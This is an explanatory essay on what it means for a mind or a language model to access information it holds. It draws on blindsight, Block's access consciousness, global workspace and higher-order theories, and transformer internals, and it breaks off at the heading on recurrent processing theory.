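# Report, reasoning and control as criteria for what information a mind or model can access

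## What does it mean for a system to hold information it cannot access?

Blindsight is a neurological condition in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing a stimulus, yet guess correctly about it more often than chance. It is the best-known case of a system holding information it cannot put to general use. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about it for half a century because it separates abilities that normally occur together. A sighted person who can point to a light can also report it and work out what to do about it. The same kind of question now arises for language models, whose internal states contain much information that never appears in the text they produce.

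The first evidence in humans came from war veterans. Weiskrantz (2010) recalls in *Looking back* that in 1973 Pöppel and colleagues flashed a light in the blind part of each veteran's visual field and asked him to look towards it. The men said they could not see the flash, but there was a weak positive correlation between where the light was and where they looked. Soon afterwards Weiskrantz, a psychologist who had studied vision in monkeys, began testing a patient called D.B. Surgeons had removed D.B.'s right visual cortex, which left him blind in the left half of his visual field, but his eye surgeon noticed that he could find an outstretched hand better than his blindness should have allowed. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, D.B.'s eye movements matched the position of a light only weakly, while his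 pointing matched it very clearly. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

Trevethan, Sahraie and Weiskrantz (2007), in *Can blindsight be superior to ‘sighted-sight’?*, compared what the patient D.B. could detect with what he said he saw. A faint striped patch appeared in one of two time intervals, and D.B. pressed a button to indicate which, so guessing would have scored 50%. In 50 trials in his blind field, mixed at random with trials in his sighted field, he was right 84% of the time and reported no awareness of the patch at all. In his sighted field he scored 56%, which is no better than chance. These are few trials with one man, and Weiskrantz (1996), in *Blindsight revisited*, notes that only a minority of patients with this kind of damage show the effect. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, also disputes the interpretation, arguing that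 such patients see consciously but very poorly, and do not acknowledge it.

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes a typical exchange in which an experimenter shows a vertical line in a patient's blind field and asks what he saw. The patient answers that he saw nothing. The experimenter then tells him to guess between vertical and horizontal, and he correctly guesses vertical.

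Three facts are easy to confuse here. First, the patient's brain represents the orientation of the line, in that some state in it reliably differs depending on whether the line is vertical or horizontal. Second, the orientation affects his behaviour, because it influences his guess. Third, on the usual reading, the orientation is not available to him. He does not volunteer it, cannot use it as a premise in reasoning, and does not use it in his plans unless someone presses him to choose. Block borrows an illustration from the psychologist Anthony Marcel, in which a thirsty patient does not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block admits that the example takes some poetic licence, because these patients probably cannot make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass.

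People without brain damage show something similar. Block describes experiments in which people count the vowels in a list of words. Afterwards they may be unable to recall or recognise the words, or even to guess above chance which ones they saw. But if "reason" was on the list, they are more likely to complete the stem "rea-" as "reason". So information can affect what people do even when, unlike blindsight patients, they cannot use it in a forced guess. A state can also carry information that has no effect on the system that holds it. A tree's rings record its age, which a botanist can read, but the tree makes no use of the record.

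The access boundary is the line between information that a system merely represents and information that it can use in the ways a stated criterion requires. Where the line falls therefore depends on the criterion. The striped patch was inside D.B.'s access boundary on most trials if the criterion is any influence on behaviour, but outside it on every trial if the criterion is what he could say about the patch.

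### Access and experience

The word "consciousness" covers at least two things that bear on these cases, and most of the later literature uses the names Block's paper gave them. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as how a vertical line looks or how a pain feels. Access consciousness is a functional notion. A content is access-conscious when it is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Rational control means guidance in light of the person's goals and instructions, and Block includes "rational" to exclude the kind of guidance behind a blindsight patient's guesses.

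On Block's account, a patient with blindsight has no experience of the line and cannot reason from it. Block therefore thinks it is a mistake to infer from blindsight that experience enables people to use information, because the patient's inability to use the information may simply reflect the loss of access. How experience and access are related is still disputed. In a model that Block takes from the psychologist Daniel Schacter, without endorsing it, phenomenal consciousness is the gateway between specialised modules (for faces, words or spatial layout) and the executive system that directs reasoning and action, so losing experience means losing access. By contrast, Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, proposes that animals had access to a shared mental workspace long before any of them had phenomenal experience.

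This section is about access. Someone could use an answer about access to decide whether a system has experiences only if they had already settled how access and experience are connected.

### Why report became the test

Researchers came to rely on report partly because behaviour had proved hard to interpret. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, trace the problem to David Ferrier, who stimulated the brains of animals in the nineteenth century. Ferrier warned that a rabbit's cry when someone pinches its foot might be a mere reflex, whereas a human subject could tell the experimenter what he felt. In the 1930s and 1940s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield collected such reports from awake epilepsy patients as he stimulated their cortex.

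Using report as the criterion also has practical advantages. Report is easy to collect, since it takes a question and an answer and no scanner. A change in skin conductance may indicate that a stimulus had some effect, but a person can say which feature of the stimulus they noticed. Report is also usually reliable in ordinary life, in that people who say there is a cup on the table can nearly always pick it up and reason about it. As long as report, reasoning and control occur together, an experimenter can measure the easiest of them and assume the other two.

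A system has report access to a content if it can state that content when asked, in words or by an agreed signal. Weiskrantz gave his patients "commentary keys". After choosing an answer about the stimulus, the patient pressed another key to indicate whether he had been aware of anything at all. One patient, G.Y., had lost most of his left visual cortex after a road accident in childhood. Lowering the contrast of a moving spot sharply reduced how often he reported awareness, but he still judged its direction accurately. Cowey and Stoerig adapted the idea for monkeys that had lost the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could locate patches of light in the affected field very well, but when they had a panel to press for "no light", they pressed it for lights in that same field.

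But a person's reports can change even when the information they hold stays the same. Before the mixed trials described above, D.B. completed 30 trials with the same patch shown only in his blind field. He scored 87% and reported some awareness on 80% of the presentations, describing it as like a finger pointing through the screen. Once the experimenters mixed in trials from his sighted field, the reports of awareness disappeared, but his accuracy hardly changed. We can't tell from the key presses alone whether his awareness faded or he applied a stricter standard for what to call awareness once trials with normal vision came in between.

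A report can also be fluent but wrong. LeDoux and colleagues describe patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to relieve epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech. When experimenters showed the written command "stand up" to the right half of one patient's brain, he stood. The half that produced his speech had not received the command, but when they asked him why he stood, he said that he needed to stretch.

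This matters a great deal for a system whose only output is text. The researchers who studied D.B. could compare where he pointed with what he said, and see that the two disagreed. A text-only language model provides no nonverbal behavior for such a comparison. Its answers to questions, its written reasoning and its choice of the next word in a story all come out as text, and text is not a report merely because it consists of words. Models also learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people describe their own thoughts, so a model can produce a plausible description of its internal processing whether or not that processing influenced the description.

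Report has also shaped research on models' internals. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* first searches for internal representations that a model is poised to put into words, then tests whether the model also uses them in reasoning and can hold them in mind when instructed to. It finds that these uses largely go together. This is substantial evidence of overlap, but a search that starts from words is poorly suited to finding anything a model reasons with but could never state.

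### How a language model carries information

Researchers can record and change every internal state of a model, which they cannot do with a patient. Readers need a rough understanding of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, to follow this work.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, so that in most designs the update at a given position has the form

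new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time, and attention moves information between positions. The model scores each position up to and including the current one by how well a vector computed there, the key, matches a vector computed at the current position, the query. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to bring in a weighted average of information from those positions. In "Marie put down her", for example, attention can bring information from "Marie" to the position of "her".

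*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that in the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the model can use the stream to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine which token is likely to come next. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process.

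A model represents things in the vectors in between. A vector with thousands of entries can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. Suppose v is the direction for "this text is in French" and h is the residual stream at some position. The dot product h · v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, indicates how strongly the concept is present. Adding a positive multiple of v to h should make the model behave more as though the text were French. A single vector can represent many concepts at once by summing their directions. A quantity with many possible values, such as a count, may need several directions to represent it.

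The three facts about the blindsight patient also appear in a small example with a language model. Someone gives the model a passage from an old text file in which every line ends at around 60 characters, and the model continues the passage with lines of the same width, though nobody has mentioned a width. This is harder than it looks because the model receives tokens, not characters, and a short word and a long one may each be a single token. To break the lines correctly, the model needs something like a running count of the characters in the current line, an estimate of how long the earlier lines were, and the length of the next word. Researchers have found that models do represent line length in characters.

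The line breaks are evidence that the model represents the width and that the width affects what it writes. They don't show whether the model can use the width for anything else. One could test report by asking the model how wide the lines are, reasoning by asking how many lines a paragraph of 600 characters would fill, and control by telling it to make its lines ten characters narrower. Even a correct answer might not show that the model can access the count it uses to place the breaks, since it could work out the width afresh from the text.

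The tests of report, reasoning and control may disagree. A model might narrow its lines exactly as instructed, yet report the wrong width when asked and miscalculate the number of lines from it. It would then have access to the width by the criterion of control but not by the other two, which leaves open which criterion marks the boundary of access.

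## Which uses must information be available for before it counts as accessed?

A model might be able to use the width of its lines in one way but not in another. Whether it has access to the width then depends on which uses matter and how many are required. The usual starting point is Block's 1995 definition of access consciousness. On this definition, a state is access-conscious if, because someone is in it, a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. Block thinks being poised for all three is sufficient for access but not necessary.

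### What the three uses involve

To meet the reasoning condition, a content must be able to combine freely with other things a person believes. Block calls such a content "inferentially promiscuous", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Stephen Stich. Someone who sees that it is raining, for example, can conclude that the match is off, that the washing is getting wet or that the forecast was wrong. Playing a part in one piece of reasoning is not enough to meet the condition. When the solution to a hard problem comes to mind all at once, something in the person must have worked through the intermediate steps, but the person cannot report those steps or act on them, and Block counts them as not accessed. Presumably they were available to only one line of reasoning.

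The word "rational" in the action condition distinguishes flexible guidance from routine. Block discusses Penfield's observations of epileptic patients who could keep walking, driving or playing the piano during a seizure, but only mechanically. They could make few decisions of a kind they had not made before. A driver in this state still used information about the road to steer, but he probably could not have used it to plan a new route. Several commentators objected to the word "rational", and Block replied that he did not mean the reasoning had to be good. The standard also depends on the kind of animal. Block agreed with the commentator Kobes that a creature does not have less access merely because it has less power to reason or act.

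Block wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, so he does not require speech. A chimpanzee that sees where someone has hidden a banana may be able to work out how to get it without being able to say where it is. He treats access as a cluster concept, in which several features usually occur together but a case can lack one and still qualify. Religion is another such concept, since Quakerism is a religion without sacred objects. He gives speech the least weight in the cluster, but says it is often the best practical guide to access. The philosopher Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, drops the separate condition for speech and treats speaking as one more rational action that only certain creatures can perform, like dancing.

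### How ready must a content be?

Block explains "poised" as ready and waiting, as someone poised to attack is on the verge of attacking. He preferred the word to "accessible" because of dormant beliefs, such as the belief, which many people learn at school, that the sun is 93 million miles from the earth. Someone can hold this belief for years without thinking of it. It remains accessible, since a question would bring it to mind, but Block did not want to count it as access-conscious while it was dormant.

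Stoljar makes a similar point with a Tintin book lying on the floor. Anyone who sees the book is disposed to reach for it if they want it, and to acknowledge that it is there if asked. Nearly every belief, intention and perception brings dispositions like these, so a definition based on dispositions alone would make nearly every mental state access-conscious. Someone who is poised to pick up the book also has the disposition, but it takes less to trigger.

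Being ready for use may still not be enough for information to count as accessed. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagines someone picturing a rainy night in Salisbury while his mind works, without his noticing, on a philosophical problem. He could turn to the problem whenever he liked, and perhaps nothing prevents him from using those thoughts in reasoning or action, but he is not conscious of them until he brings them to mind. According to Stoljar, this kind of objection led Block to give up the 1995 wording. Block turned to an idea from the psychologist Bernard Baars, whose global workspace theory describes a limited-capacity store that broadcasts its contents to many specialised processes. On Stoljar's reconstruction of the new definition, a state is access-conscious if it consists in a representation that is globally broadcast for free use in rationally controlling thought and action.

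The new wording is meant to describe what is happening to a content now, whereas "poised" describes what is about to happen. Stoljar doubts that it succeeds, because "for free use" still refers to what processes could do with the content. If the definition requires actual use instead, he argues, the philosophical thoughts in Burge's example seem to qualify, because something must be working on the problem if the solution later comes to mind. This second objection is weaker than the first, because hidden work on a problem may involve only one process, while a broadcast reaches many.

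On Stoljar's own definition, a person accesses a content when they are poised to use it because they are attending to it. Attention here is something a person does, not the transformer operation of the same name. It comes in degrees, and it normally makes people more likely to do what they were already disposed to do. With enough attention, someone who was merely disposed to reach for the book is on the verge of reaching for it. The person in Burge's example is attending to Salisbury, so his philosophical thoughts do not count as accessed.

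For drawing an access boundary, distinguishing accessed from accessible content is more useful than finding a definition that fits an everyday sense of "conscious", which is what Burge, Block and Stoljar all want. A content is accessed when it is in general use now, and accessible when it would come into general use if the person attended to it or someone asked about it. Burge's philosophical thoughts are accessible, and so is the sun's distance for anyone who learned it at school. The orientation of a line in a blindsight patient's blind field is neither accessed nor accessible in this sense, since asking the patient what he saw does not bring it into general use.

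Any claim that information is accessible has to specify what would trigger its use. Stoljar shows why with the example of a drug-enforcement officer who does not know where a suspect has hidden some drugs, but can find out by threatening him. The officer can locate the drugs in one sense, but not in another, because he has to ask somebody who knows. Experimenters are often in a similar position. With enough ingenuity they may find a procedure that gets information out of a system, but this is weak evidence that the system itself has access to the information.

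### Access that depends on prompting

A real blindsight patient can guess what is in his blind field only when someone offers him a small set of alternatives, such as X or O. In his case of super-blindsight, Block imagines a patient whose visual information is just as poor but who has learned to prompt himself at will. Without being asked, this patient says he knows there is a horizontal line in his blind field, even though he does not see it. The information just comes to him, much as some people just know what time it is. Block holds that this patient would have access to the content with no visual experience of it.

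The prompting matters less than what the patient can do afterwards. If he prompts himself, gets "horizontal", and can then combine this with something he heard an hour ago or use it to decide whether to accept a bet, the content is accessed. Before he prompted himself it was at most accessible, and it was accessible because he could prompt himself without a list of options from anyone else.

Even an ordinary patient can reason from the orientation of the line once he has guessed aloud, heard himself and believed what he said. Block does not count this as access to the visual information, because the patient is reasoning from a different state, his belief about the guess. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied a more extreme example, a soldier called Zazetsky. After a brain injury, Zazetsky could not recall the years between his childhood and the injury, and information about them came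 out only through automatic writing. He learned about those years by reading what he had written. In Block's view, this gave him the sort of access that people have to a story about someone else.

It is harder to say whether the super-blindsighter is in the same position. Kobes objected that this patient's visual state also seems to work only by causing a thought, such as "there is an X", which then produces all the other effects. Block answered that if the visual state could have effects only by causing one specific thought, its content would not be accessed, because accessed perceptual content is freely available for use in thought. The distinction is clear enough in principle, but an observer could not easily tell the two cases apart, since the patient might behave the same way in both.

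Super-blindsight does not appear to exist. Researchers had trained blindsight patients to do some things that looked a little like it, but Block reported in 1995 that every such lead he pursued had failed. In a commentary on Block's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett also disputed the description of the case. He argued that a patient who learned to cue himself would in effect have regained consciousness of the blind field, and that his vision there would differ from normal only in how little he could make out. Dennett replaces Block's two kinds of consciousness with differences of degree in richness of content and in influence. The two disagree less about access than about experience, because Block also grades access, as poor in real blindsight, medium in super-blindsight and high in normal sight.

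### Three rules for combining the uses

Suppose an experimenter tests whether a content is available for report, reasoning and control, and finds that it is available for some of these uses but not others. One rule is to go by report alone. A stricter rule requires all three uses. A more flexible rule treats access as a matter of degree, which increases with the range of uses the content is available for.

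If report were the only criterion, it would exclude people who can plainly think. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block considers patients with locked-in syndrome who lose control of the last muscle they could use to signal. A patient who is thinking through a chess problem when that muscle fails does not also lose track of the pieces. Block also describes people with profound global aphasia, who cannot produce or understand language but can see, feel pain and make clear what they want. By then he regarded reportability as a legacy of behaviourism and wrote about "cognitive accessibility" instead.

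The same difficulty arises with a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When Adrian Owen and colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis, a brain scan showed activity in her premotor cortex like that of healthy people, and it lasted 30 seconds, until Owen asked her to stop. The neuroscientist Lionel Naccache objected that nobody had collected a report from her. Block replied that imagining something on request is an intentional act, and no worse an indication of consciousness than an outward act. If he is right that her imagining was intentional, she used an instruction to guide what she did, which is rational control without movement.

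A criterion based on report alone can also count too much information as accessed. In hypnotic pain relief, a subject with an arm in cold water neither reports the pain nor tries to escape it. Using the psychologist Ernest Hilgard's technique, the hypnotist then addresses a "hidden part" of the person, which often describes the pain as excruciating and as changing over time in line with the stimulation. Block notes that this "hidden observer" reports the pain but does not control behaviour. The evidence is open to doubt, since the subject may just be going along with the hypnotist's invitation to speak as a hidden part.

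Suppose that a module in someone's brain connects only to her speech system and makes her state the room temperature correctly whenever anyone asks. She cannot use the temperature to decide whether to put on a coat or to work out whether the pipes will freeze, except by listening to her own answers. If report alone were enough for access, the temperature would count as accessed, but "accessed" would then seem to mean no more than "stated".

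Requiring all three uses gives a better answer about the talking module, but it excludes the chimpanzee and the person with aphasia. Whether it also excludes paralysed people depends on what availability for action means. The psychologist Norman Dixon raised the case of someone under curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, who is aware of something and tries to respond but cannot. Block's account can still count this person as having access, because access depends on what the system that controls action is disposed to do with a content, and the obstruction occurs later, in the muscles.

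One could relax the requirement so that information need only be available for every use the system is capable of. The chimpanzee would then qualify, but so would a thermostat. Its only use for the temperature is to switch the heating on and off, and the temperature is available for that use. To exclude the thermostat, one has to require that the control be rational, and then the number of uses no longer decides whether information counts as accessed.

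Breadth of use handles these cases better. The locked-in chess player can draw many different inferences from the position of the pieces, while the talking module can use the temperature only to give one kind of answer, and the thermostat can use it only to operate one switch. The criterion is harder to apply when two processes use the same content. People raise their voices over a noise that they are not attending to, and, as the philosopher Jennifer Church suggested, they may also move closer to the person they are talking to. It would be odd to conclude that moving closer makes the noise twice as accessed. Block denied that the noise was accessed at all, because these adjustments do not show that anyone can reason from it. He added that a standard loose enough to include the noise would also include blindsight.

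Blindsight is a problem for measuring breadth by counting processes. Patients can move their eyes towards a stimulus, shape their hands to grasp an object, catch a ball and guess between alternatives, all in response to things they say they cannot see. Counting these processes would give them a fairly high score. The score would also depend on whether grasping and catching count as one process or two, and there is no principled way to decide.

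How widely information can be used is also different from how much of it there is. People with their eyes closed can tell light from dark, which is very little information, but they can use it for any purpose they like. Some people with prosopagnosia, who cannot recognise faces, respond faster to Prince Charles's name after seeing Princess Diana's face, while insisting that they have no idea whose face it was. Their brains hold more information than in the first example, but they can do much less with it.

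A better measure of breadth is whether the system can use a content for purposes for which it has no ready-made routine. By this standard, use in two fixed routines adds little, while success at one newly invented task adds a good deal. Neither this measure nor Block's definition draws a sharp line between accessed and unaccessed content. Block says that access comes in degrees and kinds, and that he chose a notion that excludes blindsight guesses mainly because it suited his argument. Experimenters who need a yes or no answer have to choose a threshold and defend it.

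### Three profiles

Because the rules conflict, it is more informative to describe which uses the information is available for than to say whether it is accessed. Three patterns are especially useful to name.

Information is **usable only locally** if one routine process uses it and no other process can. The unattended noise would be an example if its only effect were to make the speaker talk louder. Another would be a character count that a language model used only to place line breaks.

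A content is **usable in multistep reasoning yet unreportable** if the system can draw conclusions from it, and further conclusions from those, but cannot state it when asked. The system must be able to report other things, unlike patients who reason without language. The hidden steps that lead to a sudden solution fit this description, and Block denies that they are accessed. A content used in many unrelated chains of reasoning would also fit, and there would be a much stronger case for counting it as accessed.

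A content is **reportable only under probing** if the system states it in response to a special procedure, such as a forced choice or a hint, but not in answer to a plain question. The system must also not have used the content in reasoning or rational control before the probing. The standard example is a blindsight patient's guess. Probing here means getting an answer from the system. If researchers train a classifier to read the content from the system's internal states, the system has not reported anything.

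| Profile | Uses present | Uses absent | Report alone | All uses together | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable only locally | One routine process | Reasoning, rational control, report | Not accessed | Not accessed | Very low |
| Usable in multistep reasoning yet unreportable | Reasoning; rational control needs a separate test | Report | Not accessed | Not accessed | Moderate to high, depending on how many kinds of reasoning and action can use it |
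| Reportable only under probing | An answer after a special prompt | Unprompted reasoning and control; report in answer to a plain question | Accessed only if a prompted guess counts as a report | Not accessed | Low before the prompt |

The order of testing matters for information that a person can report only when probed. Once a blindsight patient has guessed aloud that a line is vertical, he can use its orientation for any purpose by relying on what he heard himself say. If an experimenter asks for the guess first and then finds that the patient can reason from it, the experimenter still doesn't know what the patient could have done with the information before he spoke.

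## Where do theories of consciousness place the boundary?

The three profiles describe how a system can use a piece of information, but not why it can use it in some ways and not others. Theories of consciousness offer explanations that imply different boundaries. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when their brains broadcast it to many processes. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the person represents themselves as being in it. According to recurrent processing theory, feedback within the brain's sensory areas is enough for experience, even if the person can't report what they experience or reason from it.

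Global workspace theory is mainly a theory of access, while recurrent processing theory is a theory of phenomenal consciousness. Their supporters can therefore disagree about whether someone experienced a stimulus and still agree about what that person could do with it.

### Global workspace theory

Baars started from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping balance, which work quickly, in parallel and largely independently. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the global workspace as connecting these processors so they can combine their abilities in new tasks. The brain temporarily selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to processors that can then act on it. In humans, some receivers produce speech, so people can usually report what is in the workspace.

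They and the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed that the workspace is a network of neurons with long fibres. These neurons lie throughout the cortex but are denser in prefrontal and parietal areas and in the temporal areas that handle later stages of processing. When activity from a stimulus reaches the network, it can reverberate, so the brain can hold the information long after the stimulus has gone. The information can also spread quickly to the systems for speech, planning and long-term memory.

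Entry into the workspace is sudden. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, activity may start to amplify itself until it settles into a sustained pattern across much of the cortex, which is called ignition. A weaker stimulus produces activity in specialised areas that soon dies away. When researchers present a stimulus exactly at the threshold, the brain's responses fall into two groups, as if ignition either occurred or didn't on each trial. If this is right, the access boundary in human brains is sharper than Block's definition suggests.

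A lot of processing happens outside this boundary. Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), note that people process the word "four" more efficiently after a "4" that they did not notice. Unseen cues can also influence which task a person prepares to do. In another experiment, bright moving dots in one eye prevented people from seeing paler dots in the other. The unseen dots still helped them judge the direction of a later display that moved the same way, but had no effect on how confident they were. On this theory, information can influence perception, decisions and the control of action without being conscious, but it must be conscious to pass through a series of different operations, such as multiplying 3 by 4 and then adding 2.

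The theory defines access by how widely information is available, but its supporters usually test for access by asking for a report. They argue that once information reaches the human language system, other processes can use it too. This claim depends on how human brains are connected, and it would be false of someone with the talking module from the previous section, who could state the temperature of the room but not use that information for anything else. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of broadcast in a system whose connections are unknown than it is in a human.

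### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious processing

*Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing* (Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues, 2006) divides unconscious processing into two kinds, according to why the information stays out of the workspace. Processing is subliminal if the stimulus is too weak to cause ignition, even when the person attends to it. It is preconscious if the stimulus is strong enough but the person is attending to something else. In preconscious processing, the brain keeps the information in a sensory buffer for a few hundred milliseconds. The person may become conscious of it if the workspace becomes free before another stimulus overwrites it.

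The clearest evidence for preconscious processing comes from the attentional blink, in which people miss an item because they are still occupied with an earlier one. Sergent and her colleagues compared brain responses to words that people saw and words that they missed in this way. For about the first 180 milliseconds, the responses were large and almost indistinguishable. Yet people gave the missed words the lowest visibility rating, the same as when no word appeared, so a strong sensory response is not enough for report.

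The taxonomy gives a mechanism for the distinction between accessed and accessible content. Conscious content is accessed, and preconscious content is accessible while the buffer holds it. Subliminal content is neither, because attending to it doesn't bring it into general use. For example, when a visible arrow pointed to a target in the blind field of the blindsight patient G.Y., he responded to the target faster and more accurately but still said he couldn't see it.

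Subliminal information can also affect behaviour in ways that depend on instructions. If an experimenter tells people which button to press for which kind of stimulus, an unseen stimulus can activate the motor cortex in line with the instruction. The person understood the instruction consciously, and the unseen stimulus only triggered a response that was already prepared, so this doesn't show rational control. Dehaene and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunde and colleagues in which people exerted more control after a trial where they noticed conflicting information, and this affected how they processed later conflicts they did not notice. Unnoticed conflicts did not lead them to exert more control. A test of rational control therefore has to check whether the information can change what someone is prepared to do.

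Some information never becomes accessible, however strong the signal or however closely the person attends. The brain may store it only in the strengths of the connections between neurons, as it does with most of the procedures people use to think. It may be implicit in the activity of many neurons, with no small group representing it directly. For example, the primary visual cortex carries all the information needed to detect a face, but people don't see the face unless later areas extract that information. Or neurons may represent the information directly but lack the necessary connections to the workspace, as with the systems that regulate breathing.

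The face example also applies to linear probes. When a probe reads a property from a model's activations, the probe itself may be extracting that property, even if no part of the model does.

### Global availability and self-monitoring

In their 2017 paper, Dehaene and colleagues use a car's fuel light to explain global availability, which they call C1. A driver who notices the light can look for a filling station, change her route or ask a passenger for money. The car's electronics also register the fuel level, and the car may even have a map of filling stations, but its other systems can't use the fuel level, so they don't direct the car to a station.

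"What is consciousness, and could machines have it?" (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) distinguishes C1, the global availability of information for uses such as reasoning and report, from C2, or self-monitoring, which is a system's ability to obtain information about its own processing. People use C2 when they judge how confident they are, notice a mistake or realise that they don't know something. Processing that involves neither is C0, which covers most of what the brain does.

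C1 and C2 can each occur without the other. Someone may recall and describe an event but misjudge how reliable the memory is. Conversely, typists slow down after a mistake even when they don't notice it, so something in them has detected the error and changed how they type, but they can't report it. In blindsight both seem to be missing, since patients can't report the stimulus and believe they are guessing even when they do well.

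Tests of a model should therefore measure C1 and C2 separately. A model could use a fact in many tasks and be badly wrong about how reliable it is, or have an accurate internal signal of its own errors that affects only one process. Dehaene and Naccache apply both criteria to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They judge that its workspace-like structure meets C1, but describe the evidence for C2 as preliminary.

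Seven researchers, including Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, objected in a letter responding to Dehaene and colleagues that neither C1 nor C2 is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that their critics had assumed what was in dispute, because experience might be nothing more than the right combination of C1 and C2. The disagreement doesn't affect C1 as a criterion of access, since information can be globally available whether or not there is experience.

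### Higher-order theories

Higher-order theories start from the intuition that a mental state, such as a thought or feeling, is conscious only if the person is conscious of being in it. Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, calls this the transitivity principle.

On Rosenthal's version, someone's anger is conscious if she has a further thought that she is angry. That thought must not seem to her to rest on inference, so working out that she is angry from her clenched jaw doesn't make the anger conscious. The higher-order thought is usually unconscious itself, because making it conscious would take yet another thought. The theory therefore doesn't require people to constantly examine their own minds.

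This connects report to consciousness more directly than workspace theory does. To report a state is to assert that one is in it, and Rosenthal holds that such an assertion expresses a higher-order thought. Unless something else prevents the person from reporting, a state is reportable if and only if it is conscious.

But reporting a state is different from reporting its content. "The line is vertical" is about a line, whereas "I see a vertical line" is about the speaker. Rosenthal argues that people who can make one kind of report can usually make the other, since saying that it is raining has much the same force as saying that one thinks it is raining. This doesn't apply to a blindsight patient, who offers "vertical" as a guess rather than a belief. We can't assume that it applies to a language model either, since a model might state that a passage is in French without representing anything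 about its own state.

Lau and Rosenthal (2011), in *Empirical Support for Higher-order Theories of Conscious Awareness*, also describe a statistical version of the theory. Neurons are active even when there is no stimulus, so the brain has to decide whether a given level of activity is a reliable signal or noise. In this version, a perception becomes conscious when a higher-order process judges the signal to be reliable. That judgement can change while the signal stays the same, which could explain why D.B. stopped reporting awareness when the experimenters mixed in trials from his sighted field, although he remained just as accurate.

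Researchers have tested the higher-order view against workspace theory by looking for cases in which awareness changes but performance does not. In one experiment that Lau and Rosenthal describe, people distinguished two figures equally well in two conditions, but in one condition they more often said they had seen the figure rather than guessed. That condition produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain. In another study, magnetic stimulation of this area changed people's reports of awareness without reducing their accuracy on the task. Lau and Rosenthal argue that workspace theory predicts a change in performance as well.

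A workspace theorist could reply that a second, unconscious channel also contributes to performance, and that a gain in one channel offset a loss in the other. Lau and Rosenthal cite a comparison of computational models in which a hierarchical model, whose later stage monitors an earlier one, fitted the data better than a two-channel model. But the task only tested whether people could tell two figures apart, not whether they could use the figures in planning or in an unfamiliar task, where workspace theory predicts the greatest advantage for conscious information. The experiment is therefore better evidence that awareness can vary independently of discrimination than that it can vary independently of access.

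### Why reasoning might not require consciousness

Rosenthal argues that being conscious adds little to what thoughts and desires do. A person who thinks that it is raining and wants to stay dry may take an umbrella. The thought and the desire lead to this action because of their contents, which they have whether or not she is conscious of them. On Rosenthal's view, a train of thought is likewise rational because of how the contents of its steps are related, so unconscious thoughts could follow one another just as rationally.

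Rosenthal supports this with experiments on simple voluntary movements by Libet and later by Haggard. The brain activity that starts a movement begins well before the person is conscious of deciding to move. He thinks the decision that causes the movement is made first and becomes conscious only later. He speculates that each step in a chain of reasoning may likewise cause the next before becoming conscious, though he admits this would be harder to test.

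The psychologist Edmund Rolls objects that people need higher-order thoughts to find a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. Rosenthal replies that a mistaken step will probably conflict with something else the person believes, and that this conflict alone can lead to a correction. Someone who infers one Sunday that a shop is open may drop the conclusion because she also believes the shop closes on Sundays. She need not think about her own beliefs to do this. The reply works less well when the person has no other beliefs that bear on the mistaken conclusion.

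Rosenthal also cites Dijksterhuis and colleagues, who found that people made better complex consumer choices when they had not deliberated consciously. This is weak evidence for unconscious reasoning in several steps, because people might have chosen well from just an overall impression of the options. The same researchers found that conscious thought was more efficient for tasks with explicit rules, such as adding up numbers. Rosenthal thinks this is because putting the rules into words makes the thinking both more efficient and conscious.

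A variant of the word-completion task is harder to reconcile with Rosenthal's view. The experimenter shows people a word, such as "reason", then asks them to complete "rea-" to make any other word. People who saw the word can usually avoid it, but those shown it too briefly to see it tend to write "reason" anyway. Rosenthal points out that these people don't think they have seen a word, so they don't think they are breaking the instruction. He concludes that the result doesn't show that an intention must be conscious to guide action. His conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment still shows a failure of access to the word, because people couldn't use it to follow the instruction even though it influenced what they wrote.

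Rosenthal's argument covers only thoughts, desires and intentions. He sets aside the possible functions of conscious perception, including Weiskrantz's proposal that people can think flexibly about what they perceive only if the perception is conscious. He suggests that flexible thinking that draws on a perception very likely brings a higher-order thought with it. The perception would then be conscious whenever someone reasoned from it, but its being conscious wouldn't make the reasoning possible. Blindsight is therefore not a counterexample to his theory. It isn't a case of unreportable reasoning either, since the patient doesn't reason from what he can't report.

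### Recurrent processing theory

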